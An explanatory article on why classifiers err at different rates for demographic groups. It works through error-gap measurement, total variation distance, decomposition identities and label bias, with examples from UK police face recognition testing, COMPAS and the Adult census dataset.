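# Unequal error rates across demographic groups and the total variation bound

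## The error gap and how to measure it

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded information about a case to assign it to one of two classes. It might predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a scan shows disease. Classifiers often make mistakes at a higher rate for one demographic group than for another, and this can happen even when a person's group is not an input. The error gap is the difference between the two groups' error rates. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have related the size of this gap to how differently the two groups are distributed over the classifier's inputs, which they measure with the total variation distance.

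Police use of face recognition in Britain is a recent example. Forces search the Police National Database, a shared store of intelligence, with photographs of unknown people from CCTV, phones and doorbells. The software compares each photograph with about 19 million images of people in custody and returns the most likely matches. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, and NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

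NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched them against about 180,000 custody images, balanced by ethnicity and sex. In 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the volunteer. In the other 3,914 it did not, so any candidate returned was a false match. The software gives each candidate a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, it produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. When the right person was in the database, the software found them about 99% of the time for each of the three ethnic groups. The inputs to a search are a photograph, a threshold and a maximum number of matches, and do not include ethnicity.

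These figures need some care because NPL chose 0.8 as a setting where differences show up. At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, but the software missed about 8% of the people it should have found. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. A trained operator and an investigator also look at every match before the police act on it. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could start using a replacement algorithm the following year.

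### Groups, labels and errors

The features X are the information a classifier receives about a case. The label Y is the correct answer it is meant to predict, coded 1 or 0. In the police example, the label is 1 when the person in the photograph is in the database. A classifier h turns features x into a prediction h(x), also 1 or 0. A sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, divides people into two groups, numbered 0 and 1. A classifier is group-blind if its input does not include that attribute.

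The base rate p_g is the share of group g whose true label is 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with label 0 for whom the classifier predicts 1, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with label 1 for whom it predicts 0. The total error Err_g counts both kinds of mistake over the whole group:

Err_g = p_g × FNR_g + (1 − p_g) × FPR_g

The error gap is |Err_0 − Err_1|. When it is zero, the classifier satisfies accuracy parity. Equalised odds instead requires the two groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) set out both criteria in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* and point out that a perfect classifier meets them even if the base rates differ.

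The base rate matters for an imperfect classifier because it sets the weights in the formula. NPL's test, for example, gives the two kinds of error separately and no total. At a threshold of 0.8, the software missed the right person in 0.8% of searches for Black volunteers and 1.3% for White volunteers. If half of all searches concerned people who were in the database, the total errors would be about 3.2% and 0.7%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If nine in ten did, the totals would be about 1.3% and 1.2%, and the gap would almost vanish. Both calculations use the same false match rates, which differ more than a hundredfold between the groups, so a small gap in total error does not mean that the groups have similar false match rates.

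Equalised odds does not guarantee accuracy parity either. If two groups both have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, but their base rates are 0.33 and 0.54, their total error rates are 0.166 and 0.208. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, found a related pattern in a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups of patients, but the model's ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones did not. They attribute most of the accuracy differences to base rates.

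An error gap is also specific to one classifier, so an average across several may not describe any of them. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four commercial speech recognisers, which on average got 20% of words wrong for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers, a gap of five points. Google's system had rates of 26% and 16%, a gap of ten points, while IBM's had a rate of 21% for both groups.

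### Why the attribute is missing, and why it leaks back

Some organisations leave the attribute out for legal reasons. In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering race or sex in a credit decision and, with exceptions such as mortgage lending, from asking about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless a listed exception applies. Other organisations leave the attribute out as a matter of policy, because they don't want their decisions to depend on race or sex and see removing the field as the obvious way to ensure that.

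Records often lack the demographic attribute. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested their own company's software, which reads patients' clinical documents and recommends whether a US health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the case to a human reviewer. The software receives no separate demographic fields, so the company had to extract sex, date of birth and ethnicity from the documents to compare groups. The system is not strictly group-blind, because the software can also read a patient's sex where a document states it. Any organisation that does not collect the attribute can still run a classifier, but it must obtain the attribute some other way before it can compute an error gap.

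Zhao and colleagues use the phrase "fairness through blindness" for the practice of removing the demographic attribute from a classifier's inputs. They note that the classifier can still be biased, because the remaining features may correlate with the attribute. Photographs of faces are an extreme example, and medical images are a less obvious one. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites analyses in which diagnostic models had learned features that strongly encoded demographic information, although no one had supplied it.

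### Total variation distance and a three-cell example

Write P_0 for the distribution of the features among members of group 0, and P_1 for the distribution among members of group 1. A difference between them is a feature shift. To measure its size, take any event A, meaning any set of feature values, and compare the probability that each group gives it. The total variation distance is the largest such difference:

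TV(P_0, P_1) = max over A of |P_0(A) − P_1(A)|

(With infinitely many possible events, the maximum becomes a supremum.) The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. When the features take finitely many values, an equivalent formula avoids the search over events:

TV(P_0, P_1) = ½ × Σ |P_0(x) − P_1(x)|, with the sum over all feature values x

The two expressions for total variation agree because both equal group 0's surplus in probability on the values that are more common in group 0 than in group 1. No other event gives group 0 a larger surplus, because adding another value or dropping one of these could not increase it. Both distributions sum to 1, so this surplus equals group 0's deficit on the remaining values. The sum of absolute differences counts both the surplus and the deficit, so it must be halved.

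For example, suppose the features can take only three values, or cells, such as low, middle and high results on a blood test. Both groups have the same label rule r(x), which is the probability that the true label is 1 given the features. The classifier predicts 1 in the third cell and 0 in the others.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 0, P_0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of group 1, P_1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
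| Label rule r(x) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prediction h(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointwise error e(x) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The pointwise error is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a person in a given cell. Where it predicts 0, it is wrong whenever the label is 1, so e(x) = r(x). In the third cell it predicts 1 and is wrong when the label is 0, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A group's total error is the average of the pointwise errors, with the group's own shares as weights:

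Err_0 = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21

Err_1 = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.24

The error gap is 0.03. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30. The event "the person is in cell 1" attains this distance, since its probability is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other.

The classifier in this example is group-blind, but a person's cell is still evidence of their group. If the two groups are equally large, a person in the third cell belongs to group 1 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

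The small gap also masks two large, opposite differences between the groups. The false positive rate is about 6% in group 0 and 22% in group 1, while the false negative rate is about 52% in group 0 and 26% in group 1. The base rates are 0.33 in group 0 and 0.54 in group 1. The classifier is therefore within three points of accuracy parity but far from equalised odds.

### Measuring a gap from a sample

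In practice, evaluators have to estimate error rates from data, and they must first decide which groups to compare and which population the estimates should describe. The choice of population can change the results greatly. NPL examined who appeared as the top false candidate in searches for people who were not in the database, with the threshold at 0.7. When the test photographs came equally from each combination of ethnicity and sex, Black women made up 37% of those candidates. Their share fell to 9% for the same software when NPL reweighted the photographs to match police arrest figures.

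The measured gap also depends on how the groups are defined. Selvaraj and colleagues divided patients into White and non-White, which gave them larger groups but merged people whose error rates may differ. If NPL had reported only its 5.5% for Black volunteers, readers would not have seen that the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

The next requirement is a sample from the target population in which the group, the prediction and the true label are all known. NPL knew who its volunteers were, so its labels were highly reliable. Selvaraj and colleagues treated a nurse's decision on each case as the truth, so an "error" in their data is a disagreement with a nurse. They also left a case out of a comparison if its documents did not reveal the relevant attribute. Leaving out such cases does no harm if they are otherwise typical, but it distorts the gap if the software does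 worse on thinly documented patients and one group has more of them.

The sample must also contain positive and negative labels in their natural proportions within each group. Testers often break this rule on purpose to get enough cases of a rare disease. For example, Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set by drawing 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, where available. Such a set works for measuring false positive and false negative rates, but it gives the wrong total error unless the analyst reweights it by the true base rates. In the three-cell example, a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group would give a total error of about 29% in group 0 and 24% in group 1, so group 0 would wrongly appear to be the worse served.

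With a sound sample the arithmetic is short. Divide the number of errors by the number of people in each group, subtract, and attach a confidence interval to the difference. Selvaraj and colleagues use the standard 95% Wald interval, which for groups of n_0 and n_1 people is

(Err_1 − Err_0) ± 1.96 × √[ Err_0(1 − Err_0)/n_0 + Err_1(1 − Err_1)/n_1 ]

Suppose a sample of 1,000 people from group 0 and 200 from group 1 reproduces the example's error rates of 0.21 and 0.24. The two terms under the root are 0.000166 and 0.000912, so the margin is about 0.064 and the interval for the difference runs from −0.034 to 0.094. These data are consistent with an error rate nine points higher for group 1, three points lower, or the same as for group 0.

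Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With unlimited data on group 0, the margin would still be 0.059. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03 would require roughly 3,000 people in each group, which can be more than any available dataset contains for a small minority.

A result that is not statistically significant is thus weak evidence that two groups fare alike. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore fix in advance the smallest difference that would matter in their setting, five percentage points. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, they conclude that any gap is negligible. If it lies wholly outside that band, they conclude that there is a meaningful gap. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it is for the sample of 1,200 people above. On 7,166 real cases, the company found that most of its demographic comparisons fell within the band, but the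 ethnic groups were too small for a conclusion. The five-point margin is a judgement about insurance paperwork, and it would be far too wide for a system with a total error of 2%.

The Wald formula makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that every case is independent, but NPL ran several searches on each volunteer. If its 3,914 searches without a true match had been independent, the standard error of the overall false match rate of 2.7% would have been about 0.26 points. NPL gives 0.5 points, as one would expect if some faces repeatedly produce false matches. The number of people limits the precision here more than the number of photographs does.

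The formula also assumes that errors are not too rare. The false match rate for White volunteers was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, so a Wald interval would extend below zero. For a single group's rate, Sutariya and Petersen instead use the Wilson score interval, as does *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). This interval stays between 0 and 1 and is more reliable in small samples.

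### More than two groups

With three or more groups, each pair has its own error gap, so ten groups have 45 gaps. The most informative report is a table with each group's size, error rate and confidence interval. Readers who must compare many systems usually want a single number too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes several such numbers for each face recognition algorithm it tests. The false match table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It lists the lowest and highest rates, the ratio between them, the ratio of the highest to the mean, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics.

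Ratios suit rates that are tiny everywhere, since a difference of 0.0001 can be a tenfold increase, but tiny rates also make ratios hard to estimate. In NPL's figures, the ratio of the Black to the White false match rate is about 140, but the White rate is so uncertain that the true ratio could be several times larger or much smaller. The difference, about 5.5 percentage points, is known much more precisely. Another advantage of subtracting the lowest rate from the highest is that the result is itself an error gap, the largest between any two groups.

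Summary measures of this kind count chance variation in the observed rates as disparity, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. If ten groups of 200 people all have a true error rate of 0.24, the highest observed rate will exceed the lowest by about 0.09 on average. The problem also arises with only two groups. In the sample of 1,000 and 200 people, equal true error rates would produce an average observed gap of about 0.026, nearly as large as the gap in the example.

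Lum and colleagues derive the exact excess for one measure, the variance of the error rates across groups. The expected observed variance equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so one can estimate that average and subtract it. Uncertainty intervals need a second correction because analysts commonly compute them with the bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many random resamples of the data, and the resampling adds its own scatter. On a standard dataset of US incomes, disparities between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

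Testing many groups also raises the chance of a spurious finding. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. NPL judged the correction unnecessary. Its table of false match rates contains six overall comparisons, so the correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The differences between ethnic groups (p < 0.001) and between age groups (p = 0.005) would still be significant, but the difference between women and men (p = 0.025) would not.

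Comparing each group with a single reference keeps the number of tests down, but the reference has to be stated explicitly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each subgroup with everyone else. Sutariya and Petersen compare it with people who differ on every defining attribute. For example, they compare women under 25 with men 25 and over, which leaves out men under 25 and women 25 and over. The two methods can give different results for the same classifier. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, because the largest difference among dozens of small groups is often the one most exaggerated by chance.

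## Why one classifier errs more often on one group

A group-blind classifier makes the same prediction for everyone with the same features, so it can err more often on one group for only two reasons. More of that group's members may have feature values where the classifier often errs, or people with the same features may be more or less likely to have a positive label depending on their group.

An exact identity separates these causes. Each group's total error is the average of its pointwise errors, so Err_0 is the sum of P_0(x)e_0(x) over all feature values and Err_1 is the sum of P_1(x)e_1(x). Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract the sum of P_0(x)e_1(x):

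Err_0 − Err_1 = Σ e_1(x) [P_0(x) − P_1(x)] + Σ P_0(x) [e_0(x) − e_1(x)]

The sum containing P_0(x) − P_1(x) is the contribution of feature shift. It uses group 1's pointwise errors for both groups, so only the share of people at each feature value varies. The sum containing e_0(x) − e_1(x) is the contribution of different label rules. The classifier gives people with the same features the same prediction, so the groups' pointwise errors can differ only where their label rules differ. If both groups have the same label rule, feature shift accounts for the whole gap.

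That is the case in the three-cell example, where the feature-shift sum is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.03. The sum is negative because group 1 has the higher error. A larger share of group 1 is in the third cell, where the classifier errs 20% of the time, and a smaller share is in the first, where it errs 10% of the time.

Now suppose members of group 1 in the middle cell have a positive label with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The classifier still predicts 0 there, so group 1's total error rises from 0.24 to 0.33 and the difference becomes −0.12. Feature shift still contributes −0.03, because the groups have equal shares in the middle cell. The label rule contributes the remaining 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.09. The total variation distance is still 0.30, since it depends only on the features. It limits how much feature shift can contribute, as the next section shows, but not how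 much the label rule can.

Label rules can differ because a feature carries less information about one group. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give the example of credit scores, which are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved borrowers. Two applicants from different groups may then have the same score but different chances of repaying.

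The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists later applied it to the wage gap between men and women. A known weakness is that the split can depend on the choice of reference group. If group 1's label rule in the third cell of the original example falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the difference in error becomes −0.18. The identity above gives −0.12 for feature shift and −0.06 for the label rule. An equally valid version, which uses group 0's pointwise errors and group 1's shares, gives −0.03 and −0.15. The two disagree because group 1 has both more people in that cell and a higher error rate there, and half of the difference in error comes from this combination. Analysts who report such a split should say which version they used.

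### The same gap seen from the labels

An evaluator who has only a table of predictions and true labels for each group can split the difference another way:

Err_0 − Err_1 = (p_0 − p_1)(FNR_0 − FPR_0) + p_1(FNR_0 − FNR_1) + (1 − p_1)(FPR_0 − FPR_1)

A classifier's total error rate can differ between two groups because their base rates, false negative rates or false positive rates differ. Equalised odds removes the differences in false negative and false positive rates but not the difference in base rates, so it does not guarantee accuracy parity. Zhao and colleagues show that the remaining gap is |p_0 − p_1| × |FPR − FNR|, where p_0 and p_1 are the two groups' base rates. For example, if both groups have a false negative rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and their base rates are 0.40 and 0.10, their total error rates are 0.18 and 0.12, a gap of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The gap disappears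 only if the base rates are equal or the false positive rate equals the false negative rate.

Differences in false negative and false positive rates can cancel, leaving two groups with the same total error. For example, if both groups have a base rate of 0.5, a group with a false negative rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a total error of 0.2, and so does a group with a false negative rate of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.3.

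In the original three-cell example, unequal base rates contribute about −0.10, unequal false negative rates +0.14 and unequal false positive rates −0.07, which sum to −0.03. The label rule and the prediction are the same for both groups in every cell, so feature shift alone produces all of these differences. Unequal false positive or false negative rates therefore do not prove that people with the same features have different chances of a positive label.

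Zhao and colleagues also prove a general limit on the gap, for any classifier:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ |p_0 − p_1| × (FPR + FNR) + 2Δ_EO

Here FPR and FNR are the common rates, computed over both groups together. The paper calls their sum the balanced error rate, though other authors often use that name for half the sum. The equalised odds gap Δ_EO is the difference between the groups in false positive rate or in false negative rate, whichever is larger. The proof splits each group's error into mistakes on positives and mistakes on negatives, then replaces each group's rates with the common rates. This replacement adds at most Δ_EO to the bound for each label, and the remaining term is the difference in base rates multiplied by the common rates.

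The limit can be far above the actual gap. In the example of equalised odds it is 0.12, twice the true value. In the three-cell example with equally large groups it is about 0.61, while the gap is 0.03. The exact identity leads to a tighter limit, because the weights p_1 and 1 − p_1 sum to one:

|Err_0 − Err_1| ≤ |p_0 − p_1| × |FNR_0 − FPR_0| + Δ_EO

This version gives exactly 0.06 and about 0.35 in the same two examples, and it never exceeds the limit in the theorem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may not be the tightest, and they use it mainly to justify a training method that lowers the balanced error rate and the equalised odds gap together.

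### When the majority sets the decision rule

Developers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible overall, which weights each group by its size. Suppose group 0 makes up 80% of the population in the version of the three-cell example where the chance of a positive label in the middle cell is 0.4 for group 0 and 0.7 for group 1. The overall chance of a positive label in that cell is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. Since this is below one half, the best single prediction is 0, which is wrong for 40% of group 0's members in the cell and 70% of group 1's.

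| Prediction in the middle cell | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Error gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.234 |
| 1 for everyone | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.258 |
| 0 for group 0, 1 for group 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Each group could have an error of 0.21 under its own rule, so sharing one rule raises only the minority's error. More data from the same population would not help, because the classifier already uses the rule with the lowest overall error. The prediction switches to 1 only if group 1 makes up more than a third of the population, and then group 0 has the higher error.

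If a shared classifier has the lowest average error, any other shared classifier with different group errors must do worse on at least one group, because otherwise its average would be lower. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a short proof of this. In the table, predicting 1 for everyone lowers group 1's error by 12 points but raises group 0's by six.

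Fallah and colleagues let the model's designer choose the weights, which need not follow population size. If 90% of people belong to one group, a weight of 0.9 for that group is natural, but the designer may prefer 0.5 so that the larger group does not dominate. In the example, equal weights would raise the combined probability in the middle cell to 0.55 and switch the prediction to 1.

The example suggests why error gaps can't always be blamed on too few training examples from the minority, though they often are. At 20% of the population, group 1 has no influence on the prediction in the middle cell, so removing it from the training data would change nothing. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this kind of test on seven standard datasets. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, kept it in the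 test data, and measured the difference in true positive rates, which is the same size as the difference in false negative rates.

On most datasets the difference barely changed. In the Adult income dataset, it stayed at 0.08 to 0.09 when Ceccon and colleagues removed up to 80% of the women, and rose to 0.21 only when they removed all of them. On chest X-rays, where women were nearly half of the patients, removing them raised the difference from 0.01 to 0.06. They conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation. But their experiment only reduced a group's share, so it does not show what would happen if a minority gained enough weight to change the rule, as group 1 does above one third.

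### Noise, bias and variance

So far the classifier has been fixed, but a real one depends on the sample its developers trained it on. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) average the error over all possible training samples of a given size. They split the gap in this average error between groups into three parts, each of which requires a different remedy.

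Their definitions start from the optimal prediction at a point, which is the more likely label given a person's features and group. Noise is the probability that the true label differs from it. The main prediction is the majority vote of models trained on different samples. Bias is 1 where the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 where it does not. Variance is the probability that a single model disagrees with the main prediction. Averaged over each group, with weights explained below, these give

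|Err_0 − Err_1| = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

A difference in noise means that the available features predict the label less well for one group. Neither more training data nor a better model can remove this difference, so Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables. Equalizing the error rates with the same features requires making worse than optimal predictions for at least one group.

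A difference in bias means that the model cannot fit both groups well. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, the usual illustration, may be accurate where most members of one group lie and inaccurate elsewhere. The remedy is a more flexible type of model. Because the optimal prediction takes the group into account, the extra error that a shared rule causes for a minority also counts as bias here. In principle, a separate model for each group would remove that extra error, but when Chen and colleagues tried this, both groups' errors rose because each model had less data to learn from.

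Variance is the part that more training data can reduce. It tends to be larger for a group with few training examples or widely spread features, especially under a flexible model. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to unlabeled data, which is cheaper. Its algorithm predicts the missing labels, which enlarges the training set but adds label noise. Some audit tools use the term "variance" differently. In *FairTree* (2026), for instance, it means the spread of prediction errors within a group and does not involve retraining.

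The weights in the formula matter for yes-or-no predictions because they can be negative. Where a model's prediction differs from the optimal one, the model is right exactly when the less likely label occurs. Noise makes this happen more often, so it lowers the error there and has a negative weight. Variance also has a negative weight where the main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from the main prediction does better.

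These signs can make the parts hard to interpret. In the 80/20 example, each group's lowest achievable error is 0.21, so neither is harder to predict. Yet the noise term is 0.21 for group 0 and only 0.03 for group 1, and the bias terms are 0 and 0.30. The totals of 0.21 and 0.33 are correct, but the apparent difference in noise comes from the classifier's mistake in the middle cell. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise cancels when an analyst compares two models on the same data. This is true for squared error, but for yes-or-no predictions the weights change with the model, so the noise may not cancel. Comparing each group's error with its own lowest achievable error is easier, and here gives an excess of 0 for group 0 and 0.12 for group 1.

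The same example shows that more data can widen a gap. Suppose the training sample contains 51 people in the middle cell. The true probability of a positive label there is 0.46, so about 28% of samples will have a majority of positives by chance and produce a model that predicts 1. Averaged over samples, the two groups' error rates are about 0.23 and 0.30, a difference of 0.07. With 1,001 people in the cell, fewer than 1% of samples have a majority of positives, so the training mistakes that had been helping the minority become rare and the difference approaches 0.12.

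Fallah and colleagues found a similar effect in linear models. Estimating a shared model from limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if the overall loss is slight. If similar features predict the outcome in both groups, they recommend collecting more data from the group that has more weight or more variable features. If the relationships between features and outcome differ greatly across groups, and the designer does not already know how the features are distributed, they recommend samples of similar size.

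### Three datasets and their remedies

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on three prediction tasks. The first used Adult, a dataset of census records for 32,561 people in the United States. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and left sex out of the inputs. The error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 15.4 points.

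The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and its false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. In the version of the data that Zhao and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than the threshold. With those base rates, the label identity gives a gap in total error of about 12 points, which is within the interval. The difference in base rates accounts for about 5.5 points of the gap and men's higher false positive rate for 6.9, while women's higher false negative rate reduces it by 0.7. Women therefore have the lower total error, even though the model misses high earners more often among women than among men.

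To find out whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the difference in false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would reduce this difference to about 4 percentage points but leave the difference in false positive rates at about 8, roughly its value with the full dataset.

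Noise probably explains part of what remains. A method based on each person's nearest neighbours in the data put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another standard method put it at 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women. The ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one method is wrong, and the size of the difference in noise between men and women is uncertain.

Splitting the data by occupation suggested a more practical way to reduce the gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help.

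The second task was to predict from clinical notes which of 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital would die there. Error rates differed significantly across five ethnic groups. Group size doesn't explain the pattern, because Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate though they were only 3% of the sample and white patients were 71%. Base rates don't explain it either, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but very different error rates.

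More training data narrowed some of these differences. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, however, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not help. The recommended remedy was to add other kinds of information, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

The third task was to predict the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those books and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves gave almost the same remaining error for both, which suggests that bias or variance caused the difference. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell well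 below that for men's.

This is their clearest case of a gap that targeted data collection could close, and it contrasts with what Ceccon and colleagues found for under-representation. One likely reason is that a text model with thousands of word features needs many more examples than a simple model of a census table. The extrapolation is less trustworthy, because it puts the remaining error at about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean that a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly.

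Later work found that variance may account for many reported gaps. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 101 models on random resamples of the same data. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which covers US defendants whom a commercial tool had scored for risk of reoffending. For about a quarter of the people in its test data, random forests split almost evenly between the two predictions, so the result depended on which model a developer picked. Error rates for each racial group also varied widely from model to model. But the false positive rates of white and non-white defendants differed by only 2.1 percentage points when averaged over many logistic regression models.

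Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and declined to predict where the models disagreed too much. Differences between groups were small on nearly every dataset, without any method designed to reduce them. The exception was Adult, where the difference in false negative rates between men and women was 6.3 points for the average single model, and 4.1 and 5.8 points for two versions of the combined one. The reduction fits the evidence that noise contributes to the gap there, but it also comes partly from leaving out hard cases. In one version, the error rate was close to 40% among the people the system declined to classify, against 8% for the rest. Someone still has to decide those cases, and the results don't include any disparity in those decisions.

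### Wrong and missing labels

These analyses all assume that the recorded labels are correct. Labels can be wrong more often for one group, for example if doctors diagnose a disease less reliably in that group. A classifier trained on such records learns their errors, and an evaluator who uses the same records will also mismeasure the gap in error rates between groups.

To test how label errors affect training, Ceccon and colleagues changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. Changing 20% of these labels raised the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21 on the Adult dataset, and the difference between groups from 0.01 to 0.09 on the chest X-rays. On Adult, this had as large an effect as removing every woman from the training data. Changing all of the group's positive labels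 raised the differences to 0.55 on Adult and 0.48 on the chest X-rays.

The damage was much smaller on COMPAS and on Folktables, a dataset about employment, because the other features in these datasets reveal a person's group less well. A separate model could identify the sex of an X-ray patient almost perfectly, but it was much less accurate for race in COMPAS and Folktables. A classifier that can recognise members of a group can learn that group's false labels as a separate pattern. Otherwise, the false labels make it less likely to predict 1 for anyone, so both groups are harmed and the gap between them grows less.

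Wrong labels distort an evaluation in either direction. Consider people whose true label is 1 but whose record says 0. If the classifier predicted 1, a correct prediction looks like a mistake, and if it predicted 0, a mistake looks correct. Let u_1 be the share of a group with an unrecorded positive label and a prediction of 1, and u_0 the share with an unrecorded positive label and a prediction of 0. Then

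measured error = true error + u_1 − u_0

In the original three-cell example, the true errors are 0.21 for group 0 and 0.24 for group 1. If the records miss a fifth of group 1's positive labels at random, its measured error is about 0.29 and the gap appears to be 0.08 instead of 0.03. If they miss half of the positives in the first two cells and none in the third, its measured error is 0.17, and the classifier appears more accurate on group 1 than on group 0 when it is actually less accurate.

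Criminal justice data have this problem because they record arrests rather than offences. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. They reanalysed COMPAS to see how much offences that did not lead to arrest could change the results. For simplicity, they assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants.

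Measured against arrest records, the tool had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48% for white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues considered what would follow if 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to equalise the two groups' reoffending rates. If about 40% of white defendants were rearrested, as in Zhao and colleagues' version of the data, Fogliato and colleagues' formulas give an actual false positive rate between 4% and 29% and an actual false negative rate between 37% and 60%. The total error rate, 33% by arrest records, could be anywhere from 21% to 45%.

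Fogliato and colleagues find that if reoffending rates were equal across racial groups, the true differences in COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates would be larger than the measured ones under most assumptions about who reoffended undetected. This challenges some commentators' argument that the measured differences merely reflected different rates of reoffending. The result assumes that records for Black defendants are complete, but the paper also gives versions of the formulas without that assumption.

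The measured gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline regions of images, including photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers corrupted the reference outlines for one group and scored the models by how well their outlines overlapped with the references. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the corrupted references fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured with the clean references rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

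Labels may also be missing because of the classifier's own decisions. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, a situation known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore distinguishes the observed disparity from the true disparity and derives how they relate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what an analyst can infer from such data about the achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness.

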